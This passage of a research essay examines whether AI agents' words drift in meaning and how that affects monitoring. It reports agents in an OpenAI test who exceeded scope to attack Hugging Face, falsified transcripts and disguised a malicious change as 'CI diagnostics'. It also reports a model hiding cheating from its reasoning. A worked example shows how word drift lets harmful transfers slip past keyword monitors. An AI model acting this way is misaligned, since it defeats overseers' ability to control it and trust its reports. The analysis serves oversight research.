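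The drop may also occur because a model learns to continue from traces that contain its usual odd words, so an edited trace confuses it even if those words had no function. Jose raises this possibility, and suspects that the odd words are mostly remnants of training that have become slightly useful.

Part of the evidence was also wrong. Jose had run DeepSeek's R1 through a commercial host, and nostalgebraist repeated the experiment with a different host in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. Both experiments gave R1 three attempts at each of 100 difficult science questions. A language model then graded the reasoning traces, with higher scores for less legible ones.

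| Host | Average illegibility | Scored 7 or more | Correct answers | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.31 | 20.3% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Replacement | 2.28 | 0% | 40.5% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. The gibberish disappeared and R1 did better with the new host, so the original host had probably been running the model incorrectly. The share of incorrect answers fell from 78 to 48 percent on the questions that had produced the least legible traces. Jose accepted that the original results for R1 were contaminated.

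Jose still considers the removal experiments interesting. Poor text can be more useful than no text, even if ordinary English would be better. The comparison between hosts can't rule this out, since it didn't test deleting the gibberish from the original traces. Even so, the R1 results are weak support for the idea that a capable model naturally develops an unreadable language of its own.

The grading is also open to doubt. Jose had heard that the grader gave high illegibility scores to some traces that were readable but hard to follow. Kou and colleagues found a similar problem when they used a language model to judge how often OLMo-3 revised its reasoning. The model's labels showed the rate falling from 26.0 to 12.9 percent during reward training, while labels from a panel of experts on the same 60 sentences showed it rising from 1.3 to 15.9 percent.

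Models can learn a useful private code when researchers train them to use one. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) trained models to reason with invented symbols instead of words. A few symbols became very common and the rest were rarer, in a pattern similar to word frequencies in human languages. Performance fell when the researchers shuffled the symbols in a trace, so their order mattered. But the symbols had no earlier meaning, so the result doesn't show that ordinary words will acquire private meanings.

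### Whether a trace has to mean anything

Some researchers doubt that the words in a trace need any meaning for the model. If they are right, it would be a mistake to look for new meanings behind odd words or to assume that normal-looking words have their usual ones. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, compares traces to the "mumblings" of a person trying to jog their memory, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). His group replaced correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and found no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. A model they trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote invalid reasoning before a correct solution.

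Other work supports part of this view. Quanta Magazine describes a 2024 study from New York University in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable trace, and a 2025 study of open models in which 30 to 60 percent of the reasoning steps had very little effect on the answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda added the same irrelevant text to every question. This filler couldn't give the model information about any particular problem, yet it improved some answers. How much it helped depended on which filler they used.

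A word can therefore be useful without standing for anything, perhaps because it gives the model more room for internal computation or prompts a certain way of working. So if accuracy falls when experimenters delete "disclaim", the word was useful but didn't necessarily mean anything.

Traces can still carry meaning. Sullivan and Koller tested this in their small models by replacing each trace with one of similar length from another problem. The probability of the model's original answer fell by roughly 0.6 for Llama, 0.4 for Gemma and 0.9 for Qwen after reward training, so the answers depended on the trace's content, not just its length. But a trace from another problem has different numbers as well as different words, so this test can't show whether the model relied on "the cost of the dog" or only on "$100".

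Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that some negative results about reasoning came from older models and no longer apply. He was objecting to experiments by Apple researchers on whether models can reason reliably. Those results don't settle what the words in a trace mean. A model may become much better at mathematics while the connection between its words and its answers grows stronger or weaker.

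Replacing single words would be a more direct test. Suppose a trace contains "the scoreboard may check this", and a researcher suspects that "scoreboard" means the grader. The researcher could replace the word with "grader", "the score in the game" or an unrelated word, and have the model continue from each version. If the researcher is right, the model should behave much as before with "grader" and differently with the other two. If the word is only filler, the choice of replacement should matter little, apart from the disturbance that any edit causes. Nobody appears to have published such a test for the odd words in o3's traces.

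Evidence on more recent models is indirect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people or other models can monitor the model's reasoning, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Changed word meanings could contribute to such a decrease, but so could reasoning that the model never writes down. Outside researchers can seldom check which it is, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw traces.

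## Agents that talk without being trained together

In all the cases so far, training changed the agents' weights, whether in a game or while a language model learned to reason. People also let already trained language models talk to one another, on forums or in teams that write software, and these conversations normally don't change the weights. A word could still take on a new meaning through the text the agents exchange. If one agent introduces a label, others that read it can start using it too. The label then lasts as long as it stays in their context (the text a model receives as input) or in notes they pass on.

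### A forum of AI agents

Lin, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities*, looked for changes of meaning on MoltBook, a forum whose members are all AI agents. Their data covered the forum's first eight weeks. More than 170,000 agents had registered, many running on Claude, Gemini or Llama models. Some words that agents coined there caught on. "Crustafarian", for a follower of a religion that agents founded on the forum, spread to more than 80 sub-forums and over 521 agents.

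For comparison, the researchers used eight-week periods from eight English-language Reddit forums and 171 months of posts from a relationships board on PTT, a large Taiwanese forum.

They represented each word by a vector, a list of 100 numbers that a small network learns from the words that appear near it. Words that keep similar company, such as "cat" and "dog", get similar vectors. The researchers first trained one set of vectors on all of a forum's text. They then copied this set for each time slice and trained each copy further on the text from that slice alone. A slice was a week on MoltBook and Reddit and a month on PTT. Because every copy starts from the same vectors, a word's position in one slice is comparable with its position in the next. The distance it moves is

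1 − cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two vectors. The result is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles.

The table gives the average distance over all words and two other measures. "Neighbours kept" compares a word's 25 nearest words in one slice with those in the next, dividing the number on both lists by the number on either. The last column gives the correlation between how far a word moved in one step and how far it moved in the next, for the 200 or so words that moved most on each forum.

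| Forum | Average movement | Neighbours kept | Correlation between successive movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoltBook | 0.226 | 0.268 | 0.167 |
| Reddit | 0.120 | 0.384 | 0.313 |
| PTT | 0.111 | 0.332 | 0.622 |

Words on MoltBook moved about twice as far as words on the human forums, equivalent to an angle of about 39 degrees compared with 28 on Reddit. The researchers also shuffled the order of the weeks to test whether chance could explain each forum's correlation. It could for MoltBook (p = 0.41), but not for either human forum (p < 0.001).

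Lin and colleagues conclude that words can spread and stay popular among agents without their meanings settling. They argue that people in a human community remember how others have used a word, which limits how much its usage can change from one period to the next. The agents' weights retain nothing from the forum, so each time they start again from the usage they learned in pretraining.

### What else can move a word's vector

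A word's vector reflects the words around it, so it also moves when people or agents discuss the same thing in a new context. "Moltspay" began near the names of other payment tools and ended near "cli" and "npmjs", which relate to installing and running software. The name may have referred to the same payment tool throughout, while agents went from discussing what it does to discussing how to install it. "Crustafarian" was near "devout" and "scripture" in both its first and its last week, but by the end it was also near "moltatholic" and "taoism". Lin and colleagues describe this as the word dissolving into general religious talk, but a word for the followers of one religion would also move closer to the names of other religions if agents began to compare them.

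The researchers checked whether MoltBook's subjects explained the gap. Words moved further in each of its 20 sub-forums (0.172 to 0.235) than in any of the eight Reddit forums (0.055 to 0.100), four of which covered similar subjects. The choice of subjects is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the gap could still come from agents changing topics faster than people do, or from week-to-week changes in the mix of agents.

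Part of the movement may also be noise. Lin and colleagues calculated a baseline by shuffling the time slices, and still found an average movement of 0.101 on MoltBook and 0.017 on PTT. They describe this as a comparison of randomly paired slices. But random pairs should be at least about as far apart as neighbouring ones, so baselines this low make sense only if the shuffling mixed text between slices. If it did, the baselines measure how far words move when nothing changes over time. Subtracting them leaves about 0.125 for MoltBook and 0.094 for PTT, which reduces the ratio between the two from 2 to about 1.3. The paper gives no such baseline for Reddit.

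Two more results suggest a smaller gap. A second method, which compares individual uses of a word in their sentences, put MoltBook only 15 percent above Reddit. The correlation between the two methods' rankings of how far MoltBook's words had moved was only 0.11. On Chirper, an earlier platform whose agents ran on ChatGPT, words moved by 0.135 on average, close to Reddit's 0.120.

### Too few weeks to detect a settled meaning

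The correlations are weaker evidence than the distances. Eight weekly slices give seven movements for each word, so there are only six pairs of successive movements. When Lin and colleagues cut their longer human series into pieces of the same length, the average correlation fell to 0.021 on Reddit and 0.039 on PTT, both below MoltBook's 0.167. They take the fact that the uncertainty ranges for Reddit and MoltBook barely overlap as support for a real difference, but in this comparison Reddit has the weaker link between successive movements.

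That result is also hard to reconcile with the 0.313 in the table, which the paper attributes to a single eight-week period on Reddit. The paper's plot of successive movements on Reddit has 6,315 points, but 182 words over eight weeks can give at most 1,092, so some of the Reddit evidence seems to come from a longer series.

MoltBook was also new, and a new human forum might look much the same. To check, Lin and colleagues analysed the first eight weeks of r/vibecoding, a Reddit forum founded in February 2025. Its correlation was 0.082, lower than MoltBook's, and its words moved by 0.461 on average, about twice as far as MoltBook's. The researchers discount the second figure because the forum grew from 25 documents in its first week to 644 in its sixth. They emphasize that r/vibecoding passed the shuffling test and MoltBook did not, but that alone does not show a reliable difference between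 the two forums.

Even with more data, a low correlation wouldn't show that meanings had failed to settle. If a word has meant the same thing for years, its vector will still shift a little each week because the posts differ. These shifts will be unrelated to one another, so the correlation will be near zero. A word whose use is gradually becoming steadier will have a high correlation, because its large movements are followed by smaller ones.

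To separate changed meanings from changed topics, researchers would need to find out what the words referred to. They could take early and late posts on the same topic, hide the dates, and have readers work out from the full discussion what "moltspay" refers to in each. The answers would make a word-to-referent table for each period. They could also track words whose referents almost certainly stayed the same, such as country names. If those words moved as far as "moltspay" did, its movement would not be evidence of a new meaning.

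### Describing the same shape again

Controlled games can show more directly whether two agents develop a private vocabulary as they talk. When people repeatedly describe odd shapes to each other, they soon shorten their descriptions. For example, "the one that looks like an amber-orange colored dinosaur" becomes "the dinosaur". Psychologists call this kind of agreement between two partners on how to describe something a conceptual pact.

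In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a reference game of this kind with 20 coloured shapes. The agents had not been trained on the game, and they kept a full record of their conversation, including the pictures. The researchers compared them with 42 pairs of people who had played the same game.

| | People | GPT-5 agents |
|---|---|---|
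| Rounds that ended in success | 99.8% | 95.0% |
| Average length of a turn | about 7 tokens | about 59 tokens |
| Length of descriptions late in the game, compared with the start | about 30% | about 90% |

People came to use labels such as "the batman", while an agent might write "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch". The agents also made more mistakes in later rounds, when their shared history should have helped them most.

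A pair could still agree on a long description and keep using it, so *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) measures both message length and whether new words keep appearing when an item comes up again. Wang and colleagues tested whether shared wording depended on the partner. They built artificial pairs by matching rounds from two separate pairs, in which different agents described the same shape at a similar stage of the game. Both agents in an artificial pair had experience of the shape, but they had never talked to each other.

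The agents used wording shared by both partners in 97.9 percent of turns in real pairs and 98.2 percent in artificial pairs. Among people, the odds of shared wording were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in artificial ones. The agents seem to have used the same words because they were copies of the same model looking at the same shapes.

This measure is poorly suited to detecting a private agreement, because two descriptions of 59 tokens will nearly always share a word or phrase. The agents also had less chance than people to form one, because a session ended as soon as an agent revealed a shape's identifying tag. A pair of agents referred to each shape 1.7 times on average, compared with 3.9 times for people. The agents also had no reason to be brief. Vaduguru and colleagues trained their speaker for brevity as well as success. When it described similar shapes to human listeners,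 its messages became 29 percent shorter over the game, while success rose by 27 percent.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes even closer matches between copies of a model. In one experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents in several separate runs called their first short story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", though they had no shared conversation in which to agree on a title. If a group of agents shares an unusual vocabulary, its members may therefore have had it before they began talking.

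### "Claudish"

In 2026, users began using the name "Claudish" for the compressed English of coding agents based on Anthropic's Claude models. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng explains that its typical expressions, such as "gated on" and "load-bearing", already existed in technical fields, but Claude uses them unusually often and in unusually dense combinations. Deng built an online translator that includes a dictionary of these expressions, and admits he has started using some of them too.

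Anthropic's developer guide, *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, describes part of the problem. After many steps, the model can write "dense arrow-chain shorthand" and refer to reasoning that the user never saw. Anthropic suggests telling the model to spell out its terms in the final summary and to avoid "labels you made up earlier". This is the best evidence that an agent's vocabulary can grow during a task, since it comes from the developer, but the guide gives no frequency for the behavior and no examples of the labels.

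The evidence that Claudish grows stronger when several agents work together is much weaker. *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (Blockchain.News, 2026) cites a June 2026 post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, saying that the jargon intensifies over long runs with multiple agents. This is one user's observation, and the article includes no counts or transcripts. It also claims, without evidence, that agents reinforce each other's phrasing because each earns a reward for progress.

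In *Claudialect*, an engineer's essay, Jadhav (2026) attributes Claude's stock phrases to training and argues that only a new model changes them. Both accounts could be partly right if training supplies the phrases and a long run makes them more frequent. Jargon may also increase because later work is more technical. To test whether agents pick up jargon from one another, researchers could stop a long run, rewrite its earlier messages in plain English, and have the agents continue from each version. If the jargon is just as dense after the rewritten messages, copying is not the main cause.

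Most published examples of Claudish are hard to read but don't involve a change in meaning. *Why does Claude seem to make abstract things into actors*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, translates sentences from one user's conversations with Claude Fable 5. "The prompt will lag the disk" means the information in the prompt will be less up to date than the saved files. "Prompt" and "disk" keep their usual meanings, so a reader who learns the metaphor once can follow it the next time. "The run day speaks first" means a certain task takes priority. An outsider can't tell which task from the words alone, but the phrase is odd enough that a reader would know to ask.

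A stock phrase can mislead less noticeably. Jadhav recounts a case from July 2025 in which Claude Code asked whether to delete some code, the user typed "Yes please", and it replied "You're absolutely right!" A request can't be right or wrong, so the phrase only acknowledged it. A user who took the same words as a considered judgement in another context could trust them too much.

Suppose a team of agents starts a project by marking files "verified" once they have passed their tests. Later, one agent starts to use the mark for files it has only read, and the others learn from the log to treat "verified" files as untested. "All 40 files verified" is still plain English, so a dictionary of Claudish would not show that "verified" now refers to something else. Someone would have to compare the marked files with the test results.

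A false "verified" can also be an ordinary false report, which Anthropic's guide mentions as a problem in long runs. As with a lie, the other agents' behaviour would help distinguish it from drift. If they routinely run the missing tests themselves, the word may have drifted. None of the published examples of Claudish documents such a change.

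## What a person who reads the messages can conclude

An overseer is a person or monitoring model that reads agents' messages to learn what the agents are doing. If a message is gibberish, the overseer can tell that something is wrong and look for another way to find out. But when a word in a fluent message has changed meaning, the overseer sees no sign of a problem, so it reads the word in its ordinary sense and forms a false belief.

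### When a warning word changes its use

Suppose agents manage a company's customer records. They carry out 1,000 tasks a week and log each one in a sentence. In 50 of these tasks, an agent sends records outside the company without permission, and 45 of those 50 logs contain the word "export". The word also appears in the logs of 38 harmless tasks, such as saving a list as a spreadsheet. An overseer who investigates every log containing "export" catches 90 percent of the harmful tasks.

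During further training, the agents start writing "sync" for many transfers to outsiders. "Synced the March records with the partner folder" is as fluent as "Exported the March records to the partner folder". But "export" now appears in only 15 of the 50 harmful logs, so the overseer catches 30 percent of the harmful tasks instead of 90 percent.

The number of false alarms depends on what happens to the word in harmless tasks. The table gives three possibilities.

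| | Harmful tasks flagged | Harmless tasks flagged | Share of alarms that are right | Share of unflagged tasks that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 45 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 54% | 0.5% |
| "Export" and "sync" trade places in 30 harmful and 30 harmless tasks | 15 of 50 | 68 of 950 | 18% | 3.8% |
| "Export" keeps its harmless uses | 15 of 50 | 38 of 950 | 28% | 3.7% |
| "Export" becomes rarer everywhere | 15 of 50 | 10 of 950 | 60% | 3.6% |

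When the two words swap places, the overseer still gets 83 alarms a week, but an overseer who follows them up would notice that far fewer are real. If "export" becomes rarer everywhere, following up the alarms doesn't reveal the problem, because a slightly larger share of them are real than before. The monitoring may therefore seem to have improved while it misses 35 harmful tasks a week.

To find the harmful tasks it missed, the overseer has to investigate some tasks that raised no alarm. In a random sample of 100 such tasks, the chance of finding three or more harmful ones is about 1 percent before the drift and about 75 percent after the words swap meanings.

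A person who reads whole sentences would do better than a search for one word, since "partner folder" might look suspicious on its own. The example therefore applies more to automatic filters and people who skim thousands of logs than to someone who reads a few carefully.

### Reasoning traces as a safety check

The same problem could affect overseers who read a language model's reasoning. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that reading this reasoning is a useful safety check but may not remain one.

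They give two reasons why a trace may reveal what a model is doing. The first is that the model sometimes has to write its reasoning down. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, each piece of text passes through a fixed number of layers, and a result from a late layer can return to the early layers only as written text. A long enough series of reasoning steps must therefore pass through the trace. The second is that, on easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning because it tends to, even when it doesn't have to. An overseer can benefit from that tendency but can't rely on it.

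The argument about layers guarantees only that the trace contains some of the information the model uses. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle give its words completely different meanings that nobody can decode, which would defeat most monitoring. They expect models to keep to human usage by default because models learn it in pretraining. But they warn that more training on final answers could weaken this default, and cite the picture games of Lazaridou and colleagues as early evidence. New designs that reason in lists of numbers instead of words would leave much less text to read.

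Korbak and colleagues also propose ways to measure how well monitoring works, some of which would reveal more about changed meanings than others. A language model could grade traces for clarity and coherence, but it would probably give "Synced the March records" full marks. Altering a trace to see whether the answer changes would test whether the model relies on the text, but not whether people understand it. The most relevant proposal is to have agents misbehave in a test environment and count how often a monitor catches them. That count would fall if the monitor relied on a word whose meaning had changed.

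An incriminating trace is better evidence than an innocent one. A model that writes out a plan to cheat probably has one, but a harmless-looking trace could come from a model that did its harmful reasoning without writing it down. Korbak and colleagues warn that monitoring could create a false sense of safety for this reason. Even a harmful plan that is written down can look innocent if its words have changed meaning.

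METR (2025) later used simple monitoring of reasoning traces to catch models cheating on its tests, and considered the method promising for detecting more complex harmful actions. The outlook for newer models is less encouraging, given the decrease OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra.

### What METR could read

Investigators had to read agents' messages on a large scale after agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 of their messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that include their reasoning.

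The agents sent terse messages by creating folders with the text as the name. For example, one agent used "NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA" to ask for ideas about a bug whose output no other part of the program used. METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of context, but other agents often seemed to understand them immediately. The investigators suggest that the agents may have shared context because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

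Several familiar words had special uses. The agents had to retrieve a secret string, called a flag, by exploiting a particular weakness in a program. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had already seen the flag by another route, because they expected the scorer to disqualify that agent. A "causal" scorer checked how an agent had obtained the flag. In one message, however, "PREPARE_POISON" apparently referred to loading altered programs into a shared store, which is close to the usual meaning of "poisoning" in computer security. A reader who had learned only the agents' special sense would have misunderstood this message.

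METR made a similar mistake with "PHASEONE". The investigators thought it referred to a phase of a large project. They learned it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, when they had fuller transcripts. They never worked out what "binding the forge" meant.

None of this establishes semantic drift, because the messages were not fluent English and METR did not study where the special uses came from. Calling an agent "poisoned" after it has seen a forbidden answer may be a metaphor that a reader with enough context could follow, since the agent is tainted in much the same way as contaminated evidence. The incident is better evidence that a reader may need a lot of context even when most of the words are familiar.

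Much of the agents' reasoning was still easy to understand. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. METR could establish from passages like this that agents often knew nobody had authorised what they were doing.

### Decoding a private code

If agents use a private code consistently, an overseer may be able to decode it from records of what they wrote and what they did. Andreas, Dragan and Klein developed a method of this kind in *Translating Neuralese* (2017). They treat two messages as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about the world. To translate an agent's message *m*, one looks for the human message *h* that makes this divergence smallest, averaged over the situations in which a listener might receive the message:

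KL(belief after *m* ‖ belief after *h*)

In the customer-records example, suppose "sync" appeared in 60 logs a week before and after it swapped meanings with "export", but the number that recorded harmful tasks rose from 2 to 32. A listener who knows the new code and reads "sync" should put the chance of an outside transfer at 53 percent. Under the old code, "export" implied a chance of 54 percent and "sync" a chance of 3 percent. The divergence between the new estimate and the old one is less than 0.001 nats for the old "export" and about 1.14 nats for the old "sync", so the best translation of the agents' "sync" is "export".

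This objection to the danger of drift is a good one when the code is stable and the overseer has reliable records that include enough examples of harmful actions. If one task in 10,000 were harmful, the overseer would need about 300,000 tasks to collect 30 harmful ones. By then, the agents could have done a lot of damage, and further training could have changed the code again.

If separate training runs drift in different directions, as Sullivan and Koller concluded, an overseer might also need a new dictionary for each run. A word can have several uses within one group, as "poison" apparently did, so the dictionary has to account for context. Some words in a reasoning trace concern plans that the model never carries out, so the overseer has no action to compare them with.

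### Watching actions instead

An overseer could also ignore the messages and watch what the agents do. In the example, a record of every network connection would show the outside transfers, whatever the agents called them. This is often the better check, but it requires a complete and accurate record and someone who can tell from the action alone that it is harmful.

The records in the OpenAI incident were incomplete and partly false. Some agents learned to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed the output "SPOOFTEST". METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total. These were all small and obvious tests, but METR could not rule out subtler cases. Most transcripts also lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because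 the agents' computing environments sometimes reset. A dictionary built from such records would contain some of their errors.

Some actions also look harmless without the reasoning behind them. One agent gave a malicious change to private software at Hugging Face the routine-sounding title "Draft: CI diagnostics". A reviewer who saw only the proposal would have had to inspect the code to discover what it did. Reasoning traces can reveal a plan before the agent acts on it. Korbak and colleagues cite studies suggesting that a monitor that reads these traces can catch more misbehaviour than one that sees only actions.

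### Human meanings from pretraining

A third objection is that pretraining teaches language models the human meanings of words so strongly that a private code is unlikely. This is the best reason to expect most words in current traces to have their usual senses, and the plain reasoning of the agents in the OpenAI incident supports it. Agents in the two-button game that started close to English also stayed with English.

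The objection holds only if later training doesn't move the model too far from what it learned earlier. It is also weaker for rare words, which drifted most in the translation game. A single changed word matters little in a long trace about arithmetic, but it could matter a lot if a filter relies on that word. So an overseer can't infer from a thousand readable traces that a particular word, such as "export" or "verified", has kept its meaning.

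### Drift, concealment and silence

Drift doesn't require intent to mislead. The agents in the example might write "sync" simply because it was common in messages that led to success. Concealment, like lying, depends on words keeping their ordinary meanings, as the title "CI diagnostics" did.

To tell drift from concealment, an overseer can check where the unusual use appears. Drift should appear in harmless tasks as well as harmful ones, whoever will read the message, while concealment should appear mostly where an agent has something to hide. Other agents' responses also help, as they do in identifying a lie. But drift and concealment can overlap, since an agent could hide something by using a word that had already drifted.

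METR found only rare, weak signs in the agents' reasoning that they wanted to avoid detection by people. When the agents tried to falsify transcripts, their target was an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read them. They also did not seem interested in altering their written reasoning. So there is no good evidence that they used "poisoned" or "causal" to hide anything from the investigators.

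Training can also make a model leave things out. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small experimental run in which a penalty for cheating was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words about cheating became 61 percent less frequent, signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 percent, and the share of cheating that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. This can happen without any word changing its meaning, so a dictionary of the model's words would not recover what it left out.

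### Which checks bear on meaning

An overseer can tell whether a word has kept its meaning only by comparing the messages with something outside the text. The main ways of checking this require different data.

| Check | What it can reveal | Data it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency or readability score | Broken or unusual text | Messages only | A changed word that still fits its sentence |
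| People act on the messages | Whether the messages still work for human readers | People, and situations with known answers | Changes that rarely affect the outcome |
| Unfamiliar partners | Private agreements between agents that trained together | Agents that learned human language separately | Changes that the new partner shares |
| Words compared with actions | What each word goes with | Messages paired with reliable records of actions | Plans that agents never carry out |
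| One word replaced in a trace | Whether the model relies on the word, and in which sense | The ability to run the model from an edited trace | Words that have no effect on what the model does next |
| The same test repeated over time | When a word's use changed | A fixed set of situations and results from before training | Changes that happened before the first test |

Having people act on the messages is the most direct test, which is why Lazaridou and colleagues had people play the picture game. But the result depends on how researchers add up the scores. In the customer-records example, suppose a person reads every log and judges a task harmful only if the log contains "export". After the words trade places, the share of correct judgements across all tasks falls only from 96 to 90 percent, because most tasks are harmless. Researchers would see the drop from 90 to 30 percent only if they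 counted the harmful tasks separately.

Testing an agent with unfamiliar partner agents costs less than testing it with people, and is a good way to expose a code that only two agents know. But a lower success rate may also reflect the partner's lack of skill, as in the strategy game. In the colour games, some changes in meaning caused held-out listeners to make few errors or none, so a high score doesn't prove that every word has kept its old meaning.

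Comparing words with actions gives the most detail. Jacob and colleagues did this and found that the meaning of "swordman" had shifted towards spearmen. For the customer records, an overseer would count how often each word accompanied an outside transfer, a local copy or some other action. The counts should cover every common word for the action, because the fall in "export" is much easier to explain alongside the rise in "sync".

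An overseer needs to repeat the comparison over time because they can't tell from a message alone whether its words have changed meaning. They could stage the same 20 outside transfers in a test environment before and after each round of training. "Export" would appear in about 18 of the logs before the drift and about 6 after it, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a smaller change, such as a fall from 90 to 80 percent, the overseer would need about 200 cases each time.

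The tests also have to resemble real work. Korbak and colleagues point out that models sometimes know when they are being tested and may behave differently. If agents used "export" normally in tests but wrote "sync" in their daily work, the staged transfers would give false reassurance. Investigating a random sample of real tasks would help detect this, if the records are reliable.

### When a monitoring model shares the drift

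Agents produce more text than people can read, so companies increasingly have to rely on language models to oversee them. METR's investigators spent roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the transcripts, and it produced well over a thousand pages. If a monitoring model was trained alongside the agents, its own understanding of their words may have changed.

In the customer-records example, a monitor that trained with the agents might learn that "sync" often refers to an outside transfer. It would then understand the agents better than a person could. But if it reports "no exports this week, 60 syncs", the overseer will misunderstand it just as they would have misunderstood the original logs. A test of whether the monitor and the agents agree would not detect the problem, because they both use "sync" the same way.

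If a monitor only has to raise an alarm, and people train it on tasks they have investigated themselves, it helps for the monitor to know what the agents mean by their words. If it writes summaries in ordinary language, people need to check that the summaries lead them to the right conclusions. A monitor trained on the same reward as the agents is especially risky, because that reward doesn't favour words a person would understand.

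Training the monitor separately avoids this kind of co-adaptation, but a monitor that gives words their ordinary human meanings would read "sync" as harmless and miss the transfers. Even another model trained on the same tasks might not understand the messages, because its language could have drifted differently. A separate monitor is still useful as a fixed point of comparison if people regularly test it on actions they have verified.

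A monitor can understand every word correctly and still mislead an overseer if it treats the agents' approval as permission. METR used GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for about 5 percent of the agents involved in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and it often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing. For example, it didn't make clear that the "CI diagnostics" proposal was malicious and deceptive. A second copy of the model suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the proposal. METR did not attribute this to changed word meanings, and the analysis also contained ordinary errors, such as overlooking a large amount of data.
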